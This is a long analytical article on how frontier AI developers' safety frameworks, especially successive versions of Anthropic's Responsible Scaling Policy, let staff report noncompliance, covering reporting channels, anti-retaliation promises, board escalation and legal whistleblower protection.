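# Staff Reporting of Noncompliance in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

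## What a noncompliance reporting clause is and where it appears

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if the tests turn up something dangerous. Most developers began publishing theirs voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of advanced AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted a framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

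Most of the twelve work in a similar way. The company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. For example, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) (2024) set one threshold at the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, it tightens security around the model's weights (the files a thief would need to run a copy) and restricts what users can do with the model. If the company cannot put those protections in place, it holds back release or further development.

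Almost every step in that sequence happens inside the company. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), made the final decision on whether a model was safely below a threshold. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) gave the decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose, and let the board of directors reverse it. The public sees summaries afterwards, usually with sensitive details removed. Few people outside the company can know whether the testing team did the work that the framework requires, and did it properly.

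In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and listed four ways it had fallen short of the letter of the policy. One was that some tests had lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. Without these methods, a test can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic had recorded the gap in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much, but an outsider would have had little chance of finding it.

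Companies also have other checks on compliance. Anthropic's 2024 policy included an outside review of its procedures about once a year, OpenAI's first framework included independent audits of its test results, and Microsoft subjects its framework to internal audit and board oversight. But such reviews happen at intervals and depend on the records the company provides, whereas an engineer who sees a colleague skip a test can report it the same day. To do so, the engineer has to know the rule and believe that reporting a breach is safe and worth the effort.

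A noncompliance reporting clause is the passage of a safety framework that explains how staff can report suspected noncompliance and what the company will then do. Noncompliance here means a developer's failure to do what its own framework requires. This definition is limited because the company also writes the framework. For example, one of Anthropic's four shortfalls was a round of tests that it finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by clarifying how it counted the interval and lengthening it to six months, on the ground that rushed tests are worse. That may well be right, but it means that a delay staff could have reported as a breach in September was no longer a breach by November.

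### The frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Six developers' frameworks and one European code handle noncompliance reporting in different ways. Anthropic published the first version of its RSP on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in May 2024. Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework both date from February 2025, as does the draft of what became xAI's Risk Management Framework. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they meet the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out what its signatories' safety frameworks should contain.

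The frameworks are bunched in early 2025 because sixteen companies agreed, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, if they had not already done so. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all six developers among them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the three that already had a framework. Four more companies joined the commitments later.

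The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) do not include a promise to give staff a way to report breaches. The closest provision is paragraph VI, in which companies commit to develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign roles, responsibilities and resources so that they keep their other commitments. A company could read this as a reason to set up a reporting route, but it could also satisfy the paragraph with a committee and an organisation chart. Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in checking whether they follow their frameworks, but the paragraph does not mention employees. In the preamble, the signatories agree to encourage third parties to report flaws and vulnerabilities, and they refer to insiders as a possible threat to model weights.

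OpenAI's 2023 framework had no noncompliance reporting clause. Its accountability section covered only audits, access for outside researchers and governments, and safety drills. In December 2025, METR collected passages on accountability from all twelve frameworks, but only those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI mentioned employees raising concerns. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, assigned a governance board to investigate reports of noncompliance and pass serious cases to senior executives, but the passage METR quotes does not specify who may make such a report or how.

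### The seven parts of a clause

The G42 passage shows that a company can provide for one end of the process but overlook the other. A full clause would settle seven matters.

1. What staff can report. OpenAI, for instance, accepts concerns about how it carries out its framework as well as about outright violations.
2. Who can report. Microsoft opens its channels to "Microsoft employees", a phrase that on its face leaves out contractors and people who have left.
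3. Who receives the report. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, reports went to the RSO.
4. Anonymity. Microsoft gives staff the option of reporting a concern about its framework without giving their names.
5. Protection from retaliation, which means adverse treatment of someone because they reported a concern. Anthropic undertook in 2024 to write a separate policy that would protect people who reported noncompliance.
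6. Investigation and feedback. OpenAI promises to track reports, to investigate them appropriately and to take corrective action on any substantiated report, meaning one that an investigation has found to be correct.
7. Escalation to the board or disclosure to the public. Anthropic's 2024 policy had the RSO update the board regularly on substantial cases, and the company also promised to release information from time to time about the internal reports it received.

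The parts affect one another, as the third and seventh show. Anthropic's RSO received reports of noncompliance and also approved training and release decisions, so the RSO might receive a report about their own conduct. For that situation, Anthropic planned a route to one or more board members. Without such a route, a promise to investigate depends on the recipient's willingness to investigate themselves.

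A company cannot easily tell an anonymous reporter what came of a report unless its channel carries messages both ways, and an investigator with no one to question may have to drop a vague report for lack of detail. Anonymity also protects people less in a small team. If four people knew that a test did not run, a manager who reads the report has a short list of suspects, and the reporter then depends mostly on the protection from retaliation.

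The first part depends on how firm the rest of the framework is. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety plans, as public goals on which Anthropic will grade itself and "not hard commitments". It is doubtful that missing one of those goals would count as noncompliance, while failing to publish a Roadmap at all would be a much clearer case. Staff would have little to report under a framework of soft aims, even if the reporting route were generous.

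### Incidents, whistleblowing policies and the law

Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for biological-weapons assistance before every major release. The team is behind schedule, and a manager lets the release go ahead without the test. The model turns out to be harmless, and no data leaks.

The company has plainly failed to comply with its framework, but it has probably not had an AI safety incident. That term usually refers to an event in which a system causes harm or comes close to it, or in which someone steals or breaks into it. Companies tend to handle noncompliance and incidents separately. Anthropic's 2024 policy covered incidents under readiness, with drills for stolen model weights and severe jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and dealt with noncompliance in a different item. An incident can also happen without noncompliance, for example if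 a thief steals a model from a company that followed every security rule in its framework.

The distinction matters because an incident process starts with an event, such as an alarm or a customer complaint, and a skipped test usually produces no such event. In the example, the company's leaders may never learn of the missing test unless someone on the team mentions it. That model was harmless, but the next one to miss a test might not be. Staff reports are most valuable in these cases, which are also the ones where reporters see the fewest visible results from their effort.

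Some passages about staff are closer to incident reporting. In the extract that METR quotes, xAI refers to whistleblower protections for employees who raise concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An employee who knew only that a test had not been run would struggle to describe that as an imminent threat. Other internal reports concern the models rather than the company's conduct. Magic, a developer of AI coding tools, requires its engineers to tell its leadership and board immediately if a model passes one of its performance thresholds. An engineer who does so is following the framework, not reporting a breach of it.

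A general whistleblowing policy is broader than a noncompliance clause, typically covering fraud, harassment, corruption and breaches of law across the company. The people who run it may be lawyers or human resources staff with no special knowledge of model testing. A company can use such a policy to receive reports about its framework, as Microsoft does with its existing channels and OpenAI with its company-wide Raising Concerns Policy. The route already exists, staff may know it from their training, and it does not depend on the team whose work is in question. But the person who receives the report may see a missed test with no victim and no broken law, and close the case. If the framework states that staff can report breaches of it, that person has less reason to dismiss the report as out of scope.

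Legal whistleblower protection comes from a legislature and does not depend on the employer's goodwill, but it has its own conditions. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), one ground for protection is that the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Our example of a skipped test on a harmless model would fit that ground poorly. An employee who reported it might therefore have only the company's promise not to retaliate, which is harder to enforce in court than a statute.

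Whether the developer in the example broke the law depends on where it made its promise. Breaking a purely voluntary rule may not be illegal, but California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under SB 53. If the rule about the biological test were in such a framework, failing to run the test could be unlawful even though no one was harmed.

### Where the promise stands

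A promise to staff about reporting noncompliance can appear in a developer's safety framework, an internal policy, or a separate compliance framework, which some developers publish to meet legal requirements. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic calls the RSP a voluntary framework and says that where laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk in their own way, it addresses those requirements in separate compliance frameworks. A reader who looked only at the RSP could miss commitments Anthropic has made to meet legal requirements.

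The safety framework is the easiest of the three for outsiders to track. Anthropic publishes each version of its RSP with a record of changes, so anyone can see when a sentence about reporting is added or removed. Anthropic can reword that sentence with its board's approval, and the main consequence is embarrassment. A compliance framework is harder to change quietly, because a large developer that materially changes its SB 53 framework must publish the new text and its reasons within thirty days.

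Internal policies usually contain the practical details, such as who reads a report first, but they are also the hardest to check from outside. OpenAI's framework refers employees to the Raising Concerns Policy, so the value of its reporting clause depends largely on that second document. Anthropic released an updated version of its RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. For several weeks, employees had reporting channels that outsiders could not read about, including a new way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

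## How Anthropic's clause changed from 2023 to 2026

Since October 2024 Anthropic has used two wordings of its noncompliance reporting clause. The first appeared in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 of the RSP. Anthropic replaced it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and kept the new text word for word in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026. Nearly all the changes for staff therefore took effect on 24 February, the same day Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause development when its safeguards fell behind.

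### Version 1.0 (September 2023)

The first RSP introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of security and release measures that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling, meaning work that makes models more capable, or to delay new models whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant level. It tied its deadlines to model training rather than calendar dates. Anthropic had to have ASL-3 security in place before it trained a model that needed it, and it had to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It guessed that the ASL-3 rules might start to apply within a year or two.

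Anthropic promised "transparency and procedural measures to ensure verifiable compliance" with the rest of the document, including a formal process for changing the levels. Its change log for October 2024 lists an expansion of the RSO's duties, so the company already had an RSO in this period.

After a year under this policy, Anthropic concluded that the rules needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. The second conclusion is the closest Anthropic came to giving a reason for the reporting clause in version 2.0.

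### Version 2.0 (October 2024)

In the 2024 clause, Anthropic promised a process through which staff could "anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of any potential instances of noncompliance". A separate policy, which Anthropic also promised to write, would cover protection from retaliation and how reports about the officer would reach the board.

Anthropic would track and investigate any potential breach, whether staff reported it or the company found it another way. If a report proved correct, Anthropic would take proportionate corrective action and record it.

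It is unclear whether staff already had an anonymous channel when version 2.0 came out. Anthropic promised to "maintain" one in the clause, but wrote of "establishing" one in the summary at the front of the document.

The RSO had a lot of power over what happened to a report. The RSO also reviewed major contracts for consistency with the RSP and made "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the RSO or the chief executive and try to clarify the text in the next update. An RSO could therefore close a report by deciding that the reporter had misread the rule.

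One of the four shortfalls that Anthropic admitted in October 2024 was a matter of interpretation. Version 1.0 of its policy specified placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could act on its own. Anthropic switched to other tasks, which it considered a stronger test. On one reading of the old text, it should have amended the policy first. If an employee had reported the switch at the time, the outcome would have depended on whether the RSO preferred that reading.

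The board was the main check on the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Version 2.0 required the RSO to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed a material risk, while cases with minimal additional risk could wait for a quarterly summary. But the RSO decided how to classify each case, and nobody else had a duty to pass reports on.

In a footnote, Anthropic also promised staff ways to raise any other issue related to the policy, including the overall risk of its models. This went further than the clause itself, because it also covered an employee who believed that the company was following every rule but that the rules were too weak.

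### Versions 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) contains the same clause, the same duties for the RSO and the same footnotes on reporting. In that update, Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development by state programmes and split its threshold for automated AI research in two.

Version 2.2 also kept the clause as it was, but it changed what staff could report. The ASL-3 security standard specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing model weights. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

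Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month. Under the old wording, an employee could have argued that weak protection against a colleague with standing access was a breach, but the new wording put that weakness outside the standard. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It believed that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much.

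That is a reasonable argument about risk, but a reader who compared only the clauses would see no change between March and May.

### Version 3.0 (February 2026)

Anthropic rewrote the whole clause in version 3.0. The table compares the two wordings, using the seven parts from the previous section.

| Part | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Potential noncompliance with the RSP | The same |
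| Who can report | Anthropic staff | The same |
| Who receives the report | The RSO. A separate policy would provide a route to board members for reports about the RSO. | A choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient is a board member. |
| Anonymity | Staff may report anonymously | Staff may report anonymously or under their own names |
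| Protection from retaliation | Anthropic would establish a policy that protects reporters | Anthropic promises protection in the RSP itself |
| Investigation and feedback | Anthropic investigates reported and otherwise identified breaches and documents corrective action. No promise to tell the reporter the outcome. | Anthropic investigates reports promptly and documents each report and its findings. No promise to tell the reporter the outcome. |
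| Escalation and disclosure | The RSO promptly notifies the board of noncompliance that poses a material risk and regularly updates it on substantial cases and trends. Anthropic periodically publishes information on internal reports. | Anthropic updates the board every quarter on all reports and promptly notifies it of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk. It may also notify the public. |

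Staff gained most from being able to choose who receives their report. The 2024 text named no alternative recipient for someone who distrusted the RSO but had no complaint about the RSO's own conduct. That person can now go to an executive outside the RSO's reporting line. This matters because the RSO and the chief executive still jointly decide on development and deployment, the decisions staff are most likely to question.

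Anthropic guarantees a recipient on the board only for reports about the RSO's conduct. A complaint about a decision that the chief executive and the RSO made together would probably qualify, but a complaint about the chief executive alone would not. The executive who receives that complaint might well answer to the chief executive. Anthropic also does not specify that the board member must come from outside the company's management.

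Anthropic must now also give the board a quarterly update on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". Under version 2.0, the board heard regularly about "substantial cases", so it might never have learned of a report that the RSO had dismissed. A director who sees six dismissed reports about the same testing team can now ask why. However, Anthropic does not specify how much detail an update must contain, and a director would learn much less from a bare count.

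The promise against retaliation moved from a future policy into the RSP, so Anthropic would now have to change a public document, with the board's approval, to withdraw it. The RSP still doesn't define retaliation or provide a remedy for it, and those details are left to the internal reporting policy.

### What the new clause left out

Staff and outsiders also lost some protections in the rewrite, starting with Anthropic's duty to investigate breaches that nobody reported. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to investigate potential noncompliance that it had "otherwise identified", whereas under the new clause the duty begins when Anthropic receives a report. If an automated log showed that a team had skipped a test, and everyone who saw the log assumed that somebody else would report it, the old clause would require an investigation but the new one would not. Anthropic does promise regular internal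 reviews of how it implements the RSP, which might catch the problem, but that is a weaker duty than investigating a particular breach.

The duty to notify the board promptly narrowed in the same way. The RSO used to have to notify the board of any noncompliance that posed a material risk. Now Anthropic must notify the board once the company has determined that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. Making the company responsible instead of a single officer is an improvement, but outside the quarterly cycle, the board may not hear about a serious allegation until an investigation ends.

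In 2024, Anthropic promised to give the public periodic information on internal reports. The governance sections of versions 3.0 and 3.4 contain no such promise. Anthropic says only that it "may provide public notice" of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, which does not require it to publish anything.

Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which partly fill this gap. They assess the dangers of its models and the measures against them. Each report must cover noteworthy cases in which the company's protective measures differed from how it had previously described them. This could bring some breaches to light, but it would not show how many staff had raised concerns, what the concerns were about, or how many Anthropic had upheld.

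The RSP also no longer includes the footnote about raising wider issues. Anthropic's internal policy now allows informal inquiries, which help someone who is unsure about the rules but are not clearly a route for someone who thinks the rules are inadequate.

Anthropic did not explain any of these changes. Its announcement of version 3.0 said that it wanted to increase the transparency and accountability of its decision-making, but did not mention the reporting clause. The change log calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) describes the company's governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP". That is fair as a general description, but a reader could easily miss that Anthropic had changed the recipients and dropped the promise of public information.

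### The weaker promise to pause

Under version 2.0, Anthropic could not continue training a model that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. If monitoring during training showed that a new model was as capable as one that needed the standard, Anthropic would pause. The policy already had one exception. If another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

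In version 3.0 the exception became the general approach. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams.

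Anthropic will delay as needed in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches those measures.

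Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to meet the requirements for the most capable models by itself. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".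 Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Press coverage in February 2026 treated the rewrite as a retreat. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic largely did not dispute the direction of the change. It described the new commitments as "more realistic" and argued that being open about their limits was better than making a promise it might be unable to keep.

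The looser promise leaves staff with less to report. An engineer might learn that Anthropic is training a model as capable as one that requires stronger security, before that security is ready. In 2025 the engineer could have cited a sentence in the RSP. In 2026 the engineer would first have to show that one of the two situations applied, which depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell. Even an honest investigator could find such a report unsubstantiated.

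On the other hand, version 3.0 created duties that are easy to check. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must either keep its practices in line with the report or record any departures. Someone who works on a safeguard can compare the published description with the actual system and report a mismatch without knowing anything about competitors. The rewrite made it easier to report that Anthropic had failed to publish or had published something inaccurate, but much harder to report that it should have stopped. I don't think this is a fair exchange, because the decision to continue has the greatest consequences and is the one a commercial company has most reason to get wrong.

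### Versions 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026)

Anthropic updated the RSP four times in the months after the rewrite without changing the reporting clause. Other changes in those updates still matter to staff.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added that its commitments do not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so where this would make its models safer. Anthropic said this was already true under version 3.0 and that the new text only clarified it. The addition gives staff no new noncompliance to report, because it permits Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

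Version 3.2 strengthened the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the RSP. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly on model training, test results, protective measures and risk analyses, but the required topics do not include staff reports. The quarterly updates on noncompliance go to the board, and the RSP does not commit Anthropic to sharing them with the Trust.

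Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic listed no change to its governance rules.

The July update changed how much of the Risk Reports staff can see. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shared complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires it to share them with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a fast-growing company.

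The reason is plausible, since a leak of such details could do harm. But the clause depends on employees comparing what Anthropic wrote with what it did, and fewer of them can now do so in full. Staff still see more than they did under version 2.0, when most received only summaries of the equivalent reports.

### Non-disparagement agreements

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which someone promises not to criticise a company, often in return for severance pay. Since version 2.0, Anthropic has promised not to impose such obligations in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns about it. It also promises that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not prevent the person from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Being free to reveal the clause matters because a secret one can silence people without outsiders knowing.

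This promise is broader than the reporting clause. It covers job candidates and former employees as well as current employees, and it applies to any safety concern, whether or not Anthropic has broken the RSP. A former employee can therefore criticise Anthropic's safety practices in public, although the RSP does not clearly give them a way to report concerns internally.

The promise does not cover confidentiality agreements, which restrict the information people can disclose, not the opinions they can express. A former employee could say that Anthropic's testing was poor but might be unable to publish the test results that prove it. The protection from retaliation appears in the reporting clause alongside the internal process, so it is unclear whether it would cover a current employee who went straight to the press.

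### The annual outside review

Since version 2.0, Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of the RSP's main procedural commitments. The review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". For example, a reviewer could check whether Anthropic produced a risk assessment and sent it to the board, but would not judge whether the assessment was right.

In 2024 Anthropic added that it expected to adjust the list of commitments under review, because nobody had reviewed an RSP this way before. It dropped that remark in version 3.0 and kept the rest of the promise.

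The reporting clause is largely procedural, so a reviewer could check whether staff had a choice of recipients in practice and whether the board received its quarterly updates. This would be useful because outsiders cannot see the process. However, Anthropic does not say whether the clause is among the "main" commitments, and it does not promise to publish the reviewer's findings.

The RSP's rules for outside reviews of Risk Reports are much stricter than those for the annual procedural review. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve them, and Anthropic will ask them to publish their findings. The RSP has no comparable rules on who may carry out the procedural review. But version 3.4 requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for one. The procedural review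 happens every year, whatever the models can do.

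## What happens to a report inside Anthropic

In the RSP, Anthropic promises staff a way to report noncompliance, but it leaves most of the practical details to an internal document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy. That policy first became public in December 2025. Anthropic gave staff a second edition in February 2026 and published it on 24 March.

Staff already had an anonymous reporting channel when Anthropic promised to "maintain" one in version 2.0 of the RSP. In 2024, before Anthropic published that version and while Sam McCandlish was the RSO, an Anthropic employee answered questions about the process in an online discussion. The employee looked up the policy as a worried colleague would, and found two pages of instructions and a link to an outside reporting platform.

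### From a first question to the board

An engineer may suspect that a team skipped a test but be unsure whether the RSP required it. Under the February 2026 edition, staff can raise such doubts informally, and Anthropic does not count this as a report. This helps people who only want to check a rule, since few of them would ask if asking started an investigation.

In the RSP, Anthropic's duties to investigate, document its findings and update the board apply to reports, not to informal questions. If the person who answers an informal question misreads the rule, or wants the matter to go away, the concern could end there and never appear in a board update. An engineer who wants an investigation has to make a formal report.

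Staff can report noncompliance by email or through an outside hotline. An email normally shows who sent it, while the hotline lets people report anonymously. NAVEX, which sells reporting systems to employers, supplies the hotline.

The employee's 2024 account is the best public description of how the platform worked. The link was open to anyone, so staff could use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. They could describe the problem, upload documents and receive a random password for logging in later to add information or exchange messages. The employee reached the text box but did not send a test report.

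A case manager then handles the report, and the RSO or another senior leader investigates it. Because these roles are separate, the investigator is not the only person who knows the report exists. This protection is modest if the case manager works for the investigator.

Anthropic can correspond with an anonymous reporter during the investigation. This helps when a report is vague, such as "the biology team did not finish its evaluations". The investigator can ask which model and which week, and the reporter can answer without giving a name. But the reporter has to keep logging in, and someone who loses the password or stops checking may miss a question whose answer would decide the outcome.

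The board hears about reports every quarter. By then the RSO or another leader may have investigated and dismissed a report, so the update lets directors check how management handled the case but usually not take part in it.

### What changed between the two editions

The main changes that outsiders can identify concern how staff raise a concern and who receives it.

- Anthropic added reporting channels in the February edition, including the informal inquiry. An employee in December had less official help in deciding whether something was a violation at all.
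- In December, reports went to the RSO by default, and reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. The published February edition refers to another senior leader instead, and Anthropic has blacked out the names.
- The quarterly board updates in the February edition match a duty that Anthropic added to the RSP in the same month.

Anthropic also rewrote the RSP in February, changing many of the commitments whose breach staff could report. An employee's saved copy of the December policy would have been out of date on those commitments and on the published wording about complaints against the RSO, although the same person may still have received those complaints.

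### The limits of the policy

Anthropic guarantees anonymity only through the hotline. Its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, refers to "confidentiality protections" for staff who raise concerns. Confidentiality is a weaker protection, because someone at the company knows the reporter's name and promises not to share it. An employee who first reports by email cannot become anonymous later.

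The hotline also can't keep reporters anonymous when their information identifies them. When people in the 2024 discussion asked about a concern that only one person could have raised, the employee replied that Anthropic could do little beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate. That is probably correct, so an anonymous channel is least useful to some of the people with the best information.

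This problem may grow. In version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic's plans for models that could dramatically speed up AI research include using AI to analyse critical development work for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders". Such monitoring could uncover a skipped test that nobody reported. It could also flag an employee gathering evidence to report a skipped test, and Anthropic would then need to stop its security team from treating that employee as a suspect.

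The policy covers only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published as of December 2025.

The boundary can be hard to find, because Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet SB 53 and other laws. That framework covers attacks on computer systems, while the RSP's current thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. If an engineer saw a colleague skip a required hacking test, the omission might breach the compliance framework but not the RSP, in which case the RSP hotline would be the wrong place to report it. Informal outreach could help, provided that whoever replies knows both documents.

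Reporters must leave out sensitive technical information, probably because an outside company runs the hotline and a leaked description of a weak safeguard could help an attacker. The rule should do little harm when the complaint is about procedure, because a reporter can give the name of the model and the date of the missing test, and an investigator inside Anthropic can look up the rest.

Reporting is harder when the sensitive detail is itself the complaint. Suppose that one of the 200 or more employees who receive unredacted Risk Reports notices that a passage missing from the public version describes a security control incorrectly. To explain the error, the employee would have to describe the control. They could report only that a certain page was wrong and wait to be asked for details, but fairly few people could have made that report.

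Anthropic encourages contractors to report noncompliance but wrote its reporting policy for employees and board members, so contractors who report may not be sure that every protection applies to them. Contractors are also often easier to dismiss than employees, since the company can decline to renew their agreements.

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had run 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors might have been among the first to notice a model answering questions that the filters should have blocked.

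It is less clear whether this was noncompliance. Anthropic said in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, that it manually vetted users exempt from the filters. If the contractors had been properly vetted, their unfiltered chats could have been consistent with the rules. If they had not, a contractor without access to the list of exemptions would have struggled to prove it. An investigator could have checked the list quickly, which is a good reason to make it easy for contractors to report.

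**Refusing work and going to government.** The RSP's reporting clause does not give staff a right to refuse work or a route to a government agency. Anthropic promises to protect "reporters" in the clause, but someone who refuses to release a model without its required test has not necessarily made a report. Reporting the problem as well as objecting to the task would be safer under the RSP.

A participant in an earlier online discussion asked where an Anthropic employee should go if they were worried enough to want to tell the government. The RSP's clause does not specify this, and someone who contacts an agency depends mainly on the law for protection.

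### Reports about the RSO

Most of the internal procedure is consistent with the RSP. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names, someone other than the RSO can investigate, and the board receives quarterly updates. However, since February 2026 the RSP has required at least one recipient of a report about the RSO to be a board member, while the published procedure mentions only another senior leader.

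The two texts may still be compatible. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is both a senior leader and a director. In 2024 she was the board's contact for people who did not want their report to go to the RSO, and the December edition sent reports about the RSO to the president. If hers is the redacted name, Anthropic meets the requirement. It could also meet the requirement by adding a director to the recipients in a step that outsiders cannot see.

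Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public text whether Anthropic follows its own rule. Anthropic could settle the question without naming anyone by stating that the other leader sits on the board. Staff with the unredacted version can presumably check. The outside firm that Anthropic commissions each year to review its procedures could also check, if it looked at this clause.

Even a director may be too close to the decision being reported. The RSO shares the main decisions with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, so a complaint about one will often be a complaint about the other. One of the directors, Daniela Amodei, is his sister.

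A participant in the 2024 discussion raised this objection and wanted a way to report to a director who was neither of them. The employee thought a report to Daniela Amodei would get a fair hearing, but accepted that someone might find reporting to her uncomfortable. The employee said they would email another director in that situation, and offered to suggest adding this option to the policy.

Some of Anthropic's directors are chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and which can over time appoint a majority of the board. Requiring that one recipient of a report be a director chosen by the Trust would answer most of the objection, but the RSP has no such rule.

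Staff have one other way to get criticism past the RSO. When Anthropic drafts a Risk Report, it asks for internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. After the chief executive and the RSO approve the report, they must share that feedback with the board and the Trust. An employee who thinks a risk assessment is wrong, but can't point to a broken rule, may do better with this process than with the hotline. Of the two, only this process clearly reaches the Trust.

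The RSP similarly relies on staff when Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version of a Risk Report. For a highly capable model, removing too much can trigger an outside review, and Anthropic notes that the many employees with the full text "will be in a position to raise concerns" if that happens. But the review goes ahead only if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust agrees that too much was removed, or if the Trust asks for one anyway. An employee who raises the concern only with the RSO is asking the person who approved the report to reconsider it, so it would make sense to copy in a director.

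### Evidence that staff use the process

There is little public evidence of how often staff report noncompliance. The employee in the 2024 discussion would normally have raised a concern in a channel on Slack, the company's workplace chat. Colleagues occasionally posted "just wanted to check" questions there, and the employee was confident that Anthropic would welcome more serious ones.

This is one person's view, and someone willing to discuss company procedures in public is probably more comfortable speaking up than most. If it is typical, though, the number of formal reports will be a poor measure of how many concerns staff raise. A year with no hotline reports could mean that people solve problems openly in Slack, that they do not trust the hotline, or that they have forgotten it exists. Even this employee had to search a list of internal links to find the policy, and then added easier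 names for the link.

In July 2026, Anthropic described three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and the anonymous channel for breaches of the RSP. It gave no figures for any of them. A combined total would not reveal much about noncompliance, since it would include suggestions that don't allege a breach.

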